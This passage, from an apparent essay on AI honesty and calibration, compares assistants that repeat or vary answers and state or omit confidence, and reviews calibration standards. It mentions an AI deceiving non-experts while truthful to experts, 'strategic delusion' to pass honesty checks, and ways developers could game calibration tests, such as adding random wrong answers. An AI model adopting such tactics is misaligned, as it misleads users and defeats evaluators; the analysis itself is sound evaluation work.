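Both assistants that state their confidence are perfectly calibrated, but "1921, 10% sure" is a strange answer from an assistant that thinks 1911 is six times as likely. The reader learns how likely 1921 is, but little about when the theatre opened.

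Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count this kind of shortfall as a failure of honesty, because they require a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs. They cite the story of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers rowed past him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and they let him go. He believed his answer and it was true, but it left out what they needed to know. The stating sampler's fault is much milder, because it isn't trying to deceive anyone and readers can tell from its low percentage that they should look elsewhere. But 40% of the time it withholds its best answer, which the stating repeater always gives.

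They also argue that honesty depends on what the listener has at stake. In their example, Norma believes from the weather report that it won't rain, and Bob asks her because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma's belief is justified, but she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that Bob wouldn't want to rely on her belief if he knew how weak her evidence was. She shouldn't tell him flatly that it won't rain, though she could if he only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

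By the same reasoning, answering "1911" with no stated confidence might be acceptable for a pub quiz but not for someone who is about to have the date carved in stone. An assistant often doesn't know which one is asking. Stating the probability lets either person decide whether 60% is high enough.

### Reporting an internal state

An assistant might also count as honest if its answers correctly describe its internal state. This standard requires there to be a fact about what the assistant believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes work out what a model assesses to be true by examining its internals. Where they can't, the paper calls honesty "operationally undefined".

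The assistants are easy to compare in the theatre example because their beliefs are known. A single flat answer reveals almost nothing about the probabilities behind it, but someone who collected thousands of answers from the flat sampler could work out all three. The stating repeater's first answer reveals that 1911 is 60% likely, but asking again never shows how the other 40% is divided. Only the stating sampler both states the probability of each answer it gives and, over many answers, reveals the full set of years.

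Real models are harder to judge. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) doubts that either signal reliably reveals a model's degrees of belief, or that current evidence shows models have any. One reason is that a stated confidence is itself sampled. Another is that the spread of repeated answers depends on two settings, temperature and top-p. Top-p limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. A low value of either setting makes almost any model look consistent. The paper suggests that a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit is the least arbitrary choice, because it preserves the probabilities the model learned in training. Even with those settings, the paper finds no clear reason why the spread of answers should match the model's confidence.

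An accurate report of a bad belief doesn't help the user much either. Evans and colleagues worry about what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for saying false things and also for saying only what it believes, it can do both by coming to believe the falsehoods. Tuning could cause a similar problem with confidence. If it raised the repeater's belief in 1911 from 60% to 100% without making it more accurate, the flat answer would be an honest report of that belief but would still mislead the user 40% of the time. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true.

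Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that this makes honesty too easy. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector. He believes what he tells them, but he is still carrying out a plan to deceive them. If a developer deliberately trained the doubt out of an assistant to make it sound sure, the assistant's sincerity would be a similarly poor defence for the developer. The argument applies less clearly to output collapse that nobody intended.

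### Being open to checking

Users can't see an assistant's beliefs, but they may still be able to test its statements. One way is to ask follow-up questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading or mistaken, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. If the assistant's errors on different questions are at least partly independent, users can be more confident in the statement when the replies are consistent and less confident when they aren't.

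The flat sampler does well here, since asking twice reveals a disagreement 54% of the time. Repeating a question to the flat repeater reveals nothing, but a user could ask it something related, such as which anniversary the theatre celebrated in 1961. A model that had only guessed 1911 as the opening date might then give an anniversary that doesn't match that date. However, a model that learned a wrong opening date could have learned a matching wrong anniversary from the same text.

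Evans and colleagues also suggest asking the system how trustworthy a statement is. Stated confidence is weakest here because it is a claim about the assistant itself. Without reliable tools for looking inside a model, people can judge such claims only indirectly, for example by checking whether the system acts as if it had the beliefs it reports. People can see a disagreement between two answers directly, without inferring what the system believes.

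The stating sampler can be checked in both ways, so it does best by this standard, and the flat repeater does worst. According to *Lying more or less*, someone who thinks a statement is only probably false can deny having lied more easily than someone who is sure it is false. A flat answer gives an assistant's developer similar deniability, because the answer "1921" doesn't show that the model thought it only 10% likely. Repeated sampling can remove that deniability, but only if the answers vary.

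### The case for answers that vary

Variation between samples can expose an assistant's doubt to anyone who asks the same question again. It doesn't depend on the assistant's ability to describe itself, so it can reveal doubt even in a model that has never learned to state its confidence.

The flat sampler's other advantage is that when many people ask the same question, it is very unlikely to give all of them a wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the theatre. The flat repeater tells them all 1911, so there is a 60% chance that everyone is right and a 40% chance that everyone is wrong. With the flat sampler, about 600 people are right if the theatre opened in 1911, about 300 if it opened in 1912 and about 100 if it opened in 1921. On average, though, the sampler gives only 460 people the right answer, compared with 600 for the repeater.

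Which is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of people misled. If twice as many wrong answers do twice as much harm, the repeater is better, because it misleads 40% of people on average and the sampler misleads 54%. But an error that everyone shares may do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, since nobody meets a different answer that might make them look the date up. If harm grows with the square of the share misled, the repeater's expected harm is 0.40 × 1² = 0.40. The sampler's is

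0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.32

so the sampler does less harm even though it is wrong more often. People who compared their answers would also do better than people who asked the repeater. Most of them would find that 1911 was the commonest answer, which gives them the repeater's accuracy, and they would also see how doubtful it was.

The best reply is that scattered errors can be harder to find. If the theatre opened in 1912 and the repeater tells everyone 1911, the first local historian who asks will notice the mistake, and the company can correct it for everybody. The sampler has a 30% chance of giving that historian the right date, while about 700 of the other people get a wrong one. Evans and colleagues describe a more sinister version, in which an AI system tells the truth to people who know a subject and deceives those who don't. The sampler misleads people at random,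 but the people best able to correct its errors can still miss them.

Stating a probability also removes much of the danger of a shared error, which comes from false certainty. If an assistant tells 1,000 people "1911, 60% sure" and they take the number seriously, none of them will be falsely certain. But many people follow an assistant's answer despite a hedge, and if 1911 is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. The case for varying answers is therefore strongest when many people ask the same question, mistakes have serious consequences, and few users pay attention to warnings. It is weak for questions that only one person will ever ask.

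### The case against it

Each of those 1,000 people still gets a single flat claim. Someone told "1921" doesn't benefit from most others hearing "1911" unless they find out about it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the same statement can be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. In their example, Moritz tells two friends to meet at 16:15. Kin knows that he means 16:30 and named an earlier time because Bella is always late, but Bella doesn't know this. Similarly, a developer who draws 100 samples from an assistant that gives flat answers learns how doubtful the answer is, while a user who sees only one sample gets what looks like a fact.

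Varying answers are also unfair, however many people they mislead. Suppose two students ask the same question for the same assignment. One is told 1911 and gets the mark, while the other is told 1921 and doesn't, though neither did anything to deserve the difference. This hardly matters for an opening date, but it would matter if they had asked whether they qualified for a grant or what the deadline was for filing a court appeal.

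A lottery gives everyone the same chance, which makes it a reasonable way to share something scarce, like a donated kidney. An assistant's best answer isn't scarce, so the company can give it to everybody. Each person would then have a 60% chance of being right instead of 46%. If they care only about getting the right year, everyone has reason to prefer the repeater before they ask.

A better defence of the sampler is that when 1911 is wrong, the repeater gives everyone the wrong year, while the sampler gives at least some people the right one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one puts on equal treatment compared with the risk of a shared error. The stating sampler reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. A student who is told "1921, 10% sure" has good reason to look the date up, but that is extra work that a student who is told "1911, 60% sure" may decide to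 skip.

Random variation can also hide deliberate unequal treatment, because users can't easily tell whether their answers differ by chance or because of personalisation. Such treatment would be much easier to detect if the company normally gave everyone the same answer.

### The case for stating confidence

When an assistant states a probability, every user sees it in the first answer, and stating it doesn't make the answer less accurate. The main objection is that the number may look like a report of what the assistant believes but be a habit that doesn't depend on it. For example, an assistant could learn from its training text that people tend to sound unsure about provincial theatres, and write "60% sure" after any date it gives for such a theatre.

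The best reply comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They reasoned that if a model has something like a belief, one number should explain many different things it does. They tested this on three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave a model 16 different prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

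Smolin and Wilder then used some of the responses to estimate one hidden degree of belief for each case, and used that estimate to predict the other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions stayed accurate for subjects and ways of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method. The probabilities that capable models wrote down were relatively good measures of the hidden belief.

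If a model writes "60%" and also tends to take bets that are worth taking at 60% and refuse the others, its stated confidence is connected to its behavior. A habit that affected only the wording of answers would not produce this pattern. Evans and colleagues say people use this kind of indirect evidence to judge whether a human has lied. The pattern also weakens the 2024 paper's doubts about whether models have degrees of belief at all, at least for someone who thinks having a belief is largely a matter of behaving accordingly.

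Weaker models were much less consistent. The prompts supplied the facts of each case, so the study doesn't show that a model acts as consistently on its confidence in something it has to recall, such as a date. A model can also be consistently overconfident, stating 95% and betting accordingly on answers that are right 70% of the time.

Another, simpler reply to the objection doesn't require the model to have beliefs. If answers marked "60%" are right 60% of the time, a reader who trusts the number has an accurate idea of how likely the answer is to be right, wherever the number came from. The objection is therefore much weaker if honesty means leaving people well informed than if it means reporting an internal state. It also applies to sampling, because tuning can teach a model to repeat an answer just as it can teach it to write a percentage.

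#### Hedging to avoid blame

Stating doubt can also be a way to escape responsibility, since an assistant that hedged everything could never be caught in a serious falsehood. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge changes what the listener has good reason to believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility for the claim.

Evans and colleagues accept some of this risk, since they would allow an AI system to make almost any claim that it marks as sufficiently uncertain. They recognise that users could come to ignore caveats, as almost everyone ignores terms of service, but expect users to prefer systems that avoid excessive ones. An assistant can be held to a percentage more easily than to "I may be wrong", because anyone with enough of its answers can check whether its percentages are accurate. But Evans and colleagues warn that an exact probability can suggest that the speaker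 has weighed all the evidence and that there is little reason to look further. An answer such as "1911, 60% sure" is more honest if the reader understands that the percentage reflects only what the model happened to learn.

### Where the verdict changes

Whether an assistant should repeat or vary its answer depends on which kind of honesty matters and on whether it states its confidence. The table compares the sampler and the repeater in each pair, assuming that stated numbers come from the model's beliefs.

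| Meaning of honesty | Flat assistants | Stating assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Saying only what one believes | Repeater, or neither under a strict rule | Equal |
| Leaving an accurate belief | Repeater | Equally calibrated, but the repeater is more accurate |
| Reporting an internal state | Sampler, but only over many answers | Equal in one answer, sampler over many |
| Being open to checking | Sampler | Sampler |

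For a user who reads one answer and acts on it, the stating repeater is the best of the four, because it gives the most likely year and doesn't claim more confidence than it has. The flat sampler can be more honest only for people who ask again or compare answers, or if the stated number is a habit unconnected to belief or accuracy. In that last case, "60% sure" misinforms everyone who reads it, but a user who asks the flat sampler again and gets "1912" can still tell that at least one of the answers is wrong.

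## Which signal a calibration standard should test

A reader can't check the probability stated in a single answer, but a company, buyer or regulator could apply a calibration standard by asking the assistant many questions and scoring the results by a published rule. The rule matters because developers will train their models to do well on it, and an assistant can pass some rules without telling users which of its answers are more likely to be right.

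### Five possible requirements

The table sets out five things a standard could require.

| Requirement | What the test scores | What the developer must provide | How a poor assistant could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated stated confidence | The gap between stated percentages and accuracy | Answers with percentages | State its average accuracy every time |
| Semantic calibration | The gap between the share of samples that agree and accuracy | Many samples per question, at the settings users get | Add wrong answers at random |
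| Faithfulness | The gap between how sure an answer sounds and how often samples repeat it | Many samples per question | Give the same flat answer every time |
| Accurate reader beliefs | The gap between what readers come to believe and the truth | Ordinary answers for people to read | Make vague claims that are hard to get wrong |
| Answering above a threshold | Right and wrong answers at a confidence level named in the prompt | A model that can follow such an instruction | Decline everything, if the test counts only errors |

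Of the five tests, only the faithfulness test doesn't need questions with known answers, so it can use questions that real users ask.

### How an assistant can pass without informing anyone

Suppose three assistants each get 70% of questions right and give the same answer to a question in every sample. The first states 70% confidence every time. The second states 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and is right at those rates. The third never states its confidence, and the tests count its answers as 100% confident.

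| Assistant | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "70%" | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| "95%" or "45%" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Always flat | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The assistant that always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The flat assistant is the only one with a perfect faithfulness score, and it would keep that score even if all its answers were wrong.

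The Brier score and AUROC both favour the assistant with two confidence levels. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assistant gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer. But it also rewards plain accuracy. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" scores 0.09, which beats the more informative assistant's 0.15. A standard can correct for this by comparing each assistant with one that has the same accuracy, a, but always states that accuracy:

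skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

Both assistants that always state the same accurate number then score 0, and the one that says "95%" or "45%" scores about 0.30.

Semantic calibration creates a worse incentive. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always repeats its answers fails the test by 30 points. Its developer could close this gap by making it give its best answer in 70% of samples and an invented wrong answer in the rest. The most common answer would then appear in 70% of samples and be right 70% of the time, which is a perfect score. But a user who saw one sample would get a right answer only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time.

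Averages can hide errors too. Suppose an assistant answers equal numbers of geography and law questions and states 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets all the geography questions and 80% of the law questions right, its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is underconfident in geography and overconfident in law. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that worked through tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling the confidence ratings from all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number.

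Calibration at each step doesn't ensure calibration for the whole task either. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps completes all ten correctly about 60% of the time if its errors are independent, and 95% of the time if they always occur together. A standard for agents therefore has to score confidence in the whole task at several points along the way.

### Testing what readers come to believe

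*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the reader's beliefs instead of the assistant's words. It defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. For example, a doctor might read a generated case note and then estimate how likely each diagnosis is. This definition works for long texts with many claims, where a single percentage would mean little.

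Their training method begins with disagreement between samples. A base model writes many paragraphs on a topic, and a second model merges them into one, marking each claim according to how often it appeared. The base model then learns to write such paragraphs itself. In the next stage, a simulated reader uses each paragraph to answer a question, and the reward is

log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

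This is also a proper scoring rule. For the theatre question, the reader gets the highest expected reward by believing 60% for 1911, 30% for 1912 and 10% for 1921, if those beliefs are calibrated.

The trained version of Llama 2 7B left readers much better calibrated than versions trained only for accuracy, and it was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions unlike the training set. The trained model also stated its confidence throughout biographies of 500 people, which it had not been trained to write.

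This standard comes closest to measuring what users need, but its results depend heavily on the readers. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which ordinary users don't do. Cautious readers could also make a bad assistant score well. If they had learned to treat its unhedged answers as 60% likely to be right, and 60% were right, their estimates would be calibrated even though the assistant had told them nothing about its confidence.

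Vague text can also pass a calibration test. Band and colleagues attribute part of their model's accuracy on biographies to less precise claims that were still correct. A claim that an engineer influenced motor racing is more likely to be right than one that names the teams he worked for. A standard would have to fix the questions in advance, so that text too vague to answer them scores lower.

Band and colleagues trained with the logarithmic score but reported expected calibration error, because the logarithmic score is infinitely bad when a reader gives the right answer zero probability. The Brier score would avoid this problem. It would also avoid a weakness of calibration error, which lets an assistant score well by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

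### Testing when an assistant declines to answer

An assistant can also show its doubt by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The prompt states these rules. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

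p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90%.

On the theatre question, an assistant that is 60% sure of 1911 should answer at the 50% threshold, where it would expect to gain 0.2 points, and decline at 75%, where it would expect to lose 0.6. Together, the two responses show that its confidence lies between 50% and 75%. The test works even if the assistant never states a number and gives the same year in every sample. It also discourages random answers, because an assistant that drew its year at random from the same beliefs would expect to lose 0.08 points at the 50% threshold.

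Kalai and colleagues call the right pattern of answering and declining behavioural calibration, and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The audit needs to count points. A low error rate isn't enough, because an assistant that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. A pass mark for accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose an assistant knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses the other 20 wrongly. Its 80% accuracy clears a 75% mark, but with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores only 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points. It could have scored 80 by declining to guess.

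Testing every threshold turns out to be equivalent to asking for a number. Suppose an assistant answers whenever its confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, and the tester rescales the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

c − c²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − c)²]

and a wrong one costs c²/2. These are the Brier penalties for right and wrong answers, halved and, for right answers, subtracted from a fixed reward. An assistant that declines at the right points therefore scores as well as one that states the same confidence as a percentage.

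Models may not follow a confidence threshold just because a prompt names one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and presents a new method to fix this. There is some evidence that models have a suitable signal for this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's answer probabilities, after a correction for calibration, were the best predictor of when it declined to answer. GPT-4o tended to decline when these probabilities were low, even without an instruction about thresholds.

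Kalai and colleagues want thresholds in the main tests companies use to compare models, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, and not only in a separate honesty test. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, guessing never scores worse than declining. A developer whose model declines when unsure could therefore pass a calibration standard but score lower on the better-known tests.

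### Confidence that changes with the wording

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with whether answers are correct. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues argued that confidence should also stay the same when a prompt or an answer is rephrased, and change when the answer's meaning changes.

They used a simulation to show that the usual measures can rate a confidence method highly even if it ignores the answer. Each of 100,000 questions had a random difficulty and ten answers, and the difficulty set each answer's chance of being right. One method estimated confidence from the difficulty alone, so it gave all ten answers to a question the same number. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 both look excellent. On the theatre question, a method like this would give 1911 and 1921 the same confidence.

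Xia and colleagues then tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models, using 4,000 factual questions. Stated confidence typically moved by about 10 points when they changed how the prompt requested it, for example by switching between "probability" and "certainty" or asking for a phrase instead of a percentage. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. Some movement is unavoidable with phrases, since a model that would say 85% has to choose between "very good chance", which the researchers counted as 80%, and "highly likely", which they counted as 90%. When they changed only the instruction for giving the answer, stated confidence moved by about 3 points.

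Stated confidence was also poor at telling different answers apart. Its average sensitivity score was 0.065, below the 0.091 for random numbers. GPT-4o and the large Mistral and Llama models scored higher than random numbers, but no Qwen or OLMo model did. Another method, which asks the model whether an answer is true and takes the probability of the word "True", scored 0.229.

These tests are useful additions to a standard, but they can't replace checking stated confidence against whether the answers are correct. An assistant that always says "90%" is perfectly stable, however often it is wrong. The sensitivity score ignores direction, so a model could do well by giving wrong answers more confidence than right ones. The study also left out methods based on agreement between samples, so it can't show whether that signal would do better on these tests.

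#### Should the number stay the same across samples?

If an assistant gives the same answer twice on the same evidence, its stated confidence should be about the same both times. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right, and the assistant states 30% confidence in half its samples and 90% in the other half. The average is correct, but each user sees only one of the two numbers. The expected Brier penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.33 because the variance of the stated confidence, 0.09, is added to it.

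An assistant's stated confidence should change when its answer does. If it is asked what year a theatre opened, "1911, 60% sure" and "1912, 30% sure" are consistent with each other, but "1911, 90% sure" and "1912, 90% sure" can't both be accurate, because the theatre opened only once. A new search result or a longer calculation can also justify a different confidence. A standard should therefore test stability only when the assistant gives the same answer on the same evidence. It should also test discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to state the same confidence for every answer.

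### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their assistants, in published rules, to express uncertainty. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to communicate uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm. By default, the assistant should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer requests them. OpenAI has since revised the document, for instance to add the principles for younger users in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

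OpenAI also ranks possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no points, but adding them could make it a test. If these results scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points respectively, an assistant would do best to decline when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer without a hedge above 75%. At 60%, "I think it was 1911" has an expected score of 0.2, while "1911" has one of −0.4. Different points would move these boundaries, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how sure an assistant must be to drop the hedge.

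These rules concern stated confidence. The closest OpenAI comes to a rule about variation is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. That rule is meant to stop the assistant from agreeing with users to please them, and it doesn't mention different answers to identical questions.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude's beliefs should therefore fit the evidence, and its words should fit its beliefs. An assistant could meet either requirement alone. For example, an overconfident assistant that accurately reports its confidence meets only the second. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they serve to avoid controversy or placate people, which rules out one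 easy way to avoid being wrong. The constitution's section on honesty doesn't specify how to measure any of this, so Claude's confidence could mean a probability, a share of samples or something else inside the model.

The EU's AI Act regulates accuracy for a whole system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires information that helps the organisations using these systems interpret their output. Article 50, which also covers ordinary chatbots, requires companies to ensure people know they are dealing with AI. None of these articles sets a test for confidence in a single answer or for variation between samples. However, Article 15 requires the European Commission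 to encourage the development of accuracy benchmarks, which could include a calibration test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation" as a risk, a term that covers both false content that a system presents confidently and output that contradicts what the system said earlier in the same context. The profile therefore touches on both signals, but its description of contradiction doesn't include different answers given to two people in separate chats.

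### Scales for words such as "likely"

OpenAI's preference for everyday phrases creates a problem for a standard that scores percentages. Most users never see those percentages, but anyone testing ordinary answers has to decide what "probably" means. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have solved the same problem with official scales, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) sets for its authors and a directive on analytic standards sets for US intelligence agencies. The table compares these with the scale that Xia and colleagues used to turn models' phrases into numbers.

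| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (or highly likely) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 70% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 20% |

An assistant whose "likely" answers are right 60% of the time would meet the US intelligence definition but fail the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "likely" answers that are right 95% of the time would fit its definition, although "very likely" would be more informative. The US scale's ranges don't overlap, which makes it a stricter test because it also detects understated confidence. Users would need to see whichever scale is used, because otherwise they have no reason to interpret "likely" as the standard defines it.

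Both organisations also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. IPCC authors base their level of confidence on the quality of the evidence and the agreement between sources. US analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. An assistant could do the same by saying, "It probably opened in 1911. I'm relying on memory and haven't found a source." Agreement between ten samples from one model shouldn't count as agreement between sources, since all ten depend on the same training.

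### One signal, both, or an audit

The best argument for testing only stated confidence is that users can see it. A standard can also score it against known answers without looking inside the model. The main risk is that a developer trains the assistant to state well-calibrated confidence only on the kinds of question in the test. Keeping the questions private, replacing them regularly and scoring each subject separately would reduce that risk.

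Output collapse makes variation between samples a poor guide to a finished assistant's uncertainty. A test that used only samples would avoid relying on what the assistant says about itself, but a developer could pass it by adding random errors.

A standard shouldn't require both varied answers and stated confidence. An assistant that always says "1911, 60% sure" would fail because its samples all agree. To pass, it would have to give some people a less likely year.

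An audit can use the samples without requiring them to match the stated figure. On a question with one right answer, the share of samples that are right can't be larger than the share of the most common answer. Call that share m, and let C be the average confidence stated across all the samples. If C is larger than m, the assistant must be overconfident on that question by at least

C − m

whatever the right answer is. Suppose an assistant answers 1911, 1912 and 1921 in 60%, 30% and 10% of samples and says "95% sure" each time. At most 60% of its samples can be right, so it overstates its confidence by at least 35 points. If it stated 60%, 30% and 10% for the three years, its average would be 46% and the audit would find no fault. Nor would it find fault with an assistant that always says "1911, 60% sure".

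Because this audit needs no answer key, it could cover the obscure questions that real users ask. The developer would have to supply samples generated separately, not reused from storage, with the same settings users get. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of how often the assistant gives a particular answer to one question, so an auditor would look for a pattern across many questions. The audit detects only overstated confidence, and it misses cases where an assistant confidently repeats the same wrong answer, which can be found only by checking against known answers.

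Samples from the base model could help an auditor decide which answers to check. If the base model's answers to a question vary widely but the finished assistant always gives the same one with a stated confidence of 95%, later training may have taught it the fact or merely removed the signs of doubt. The auditor would have to look up the answer to find out which.
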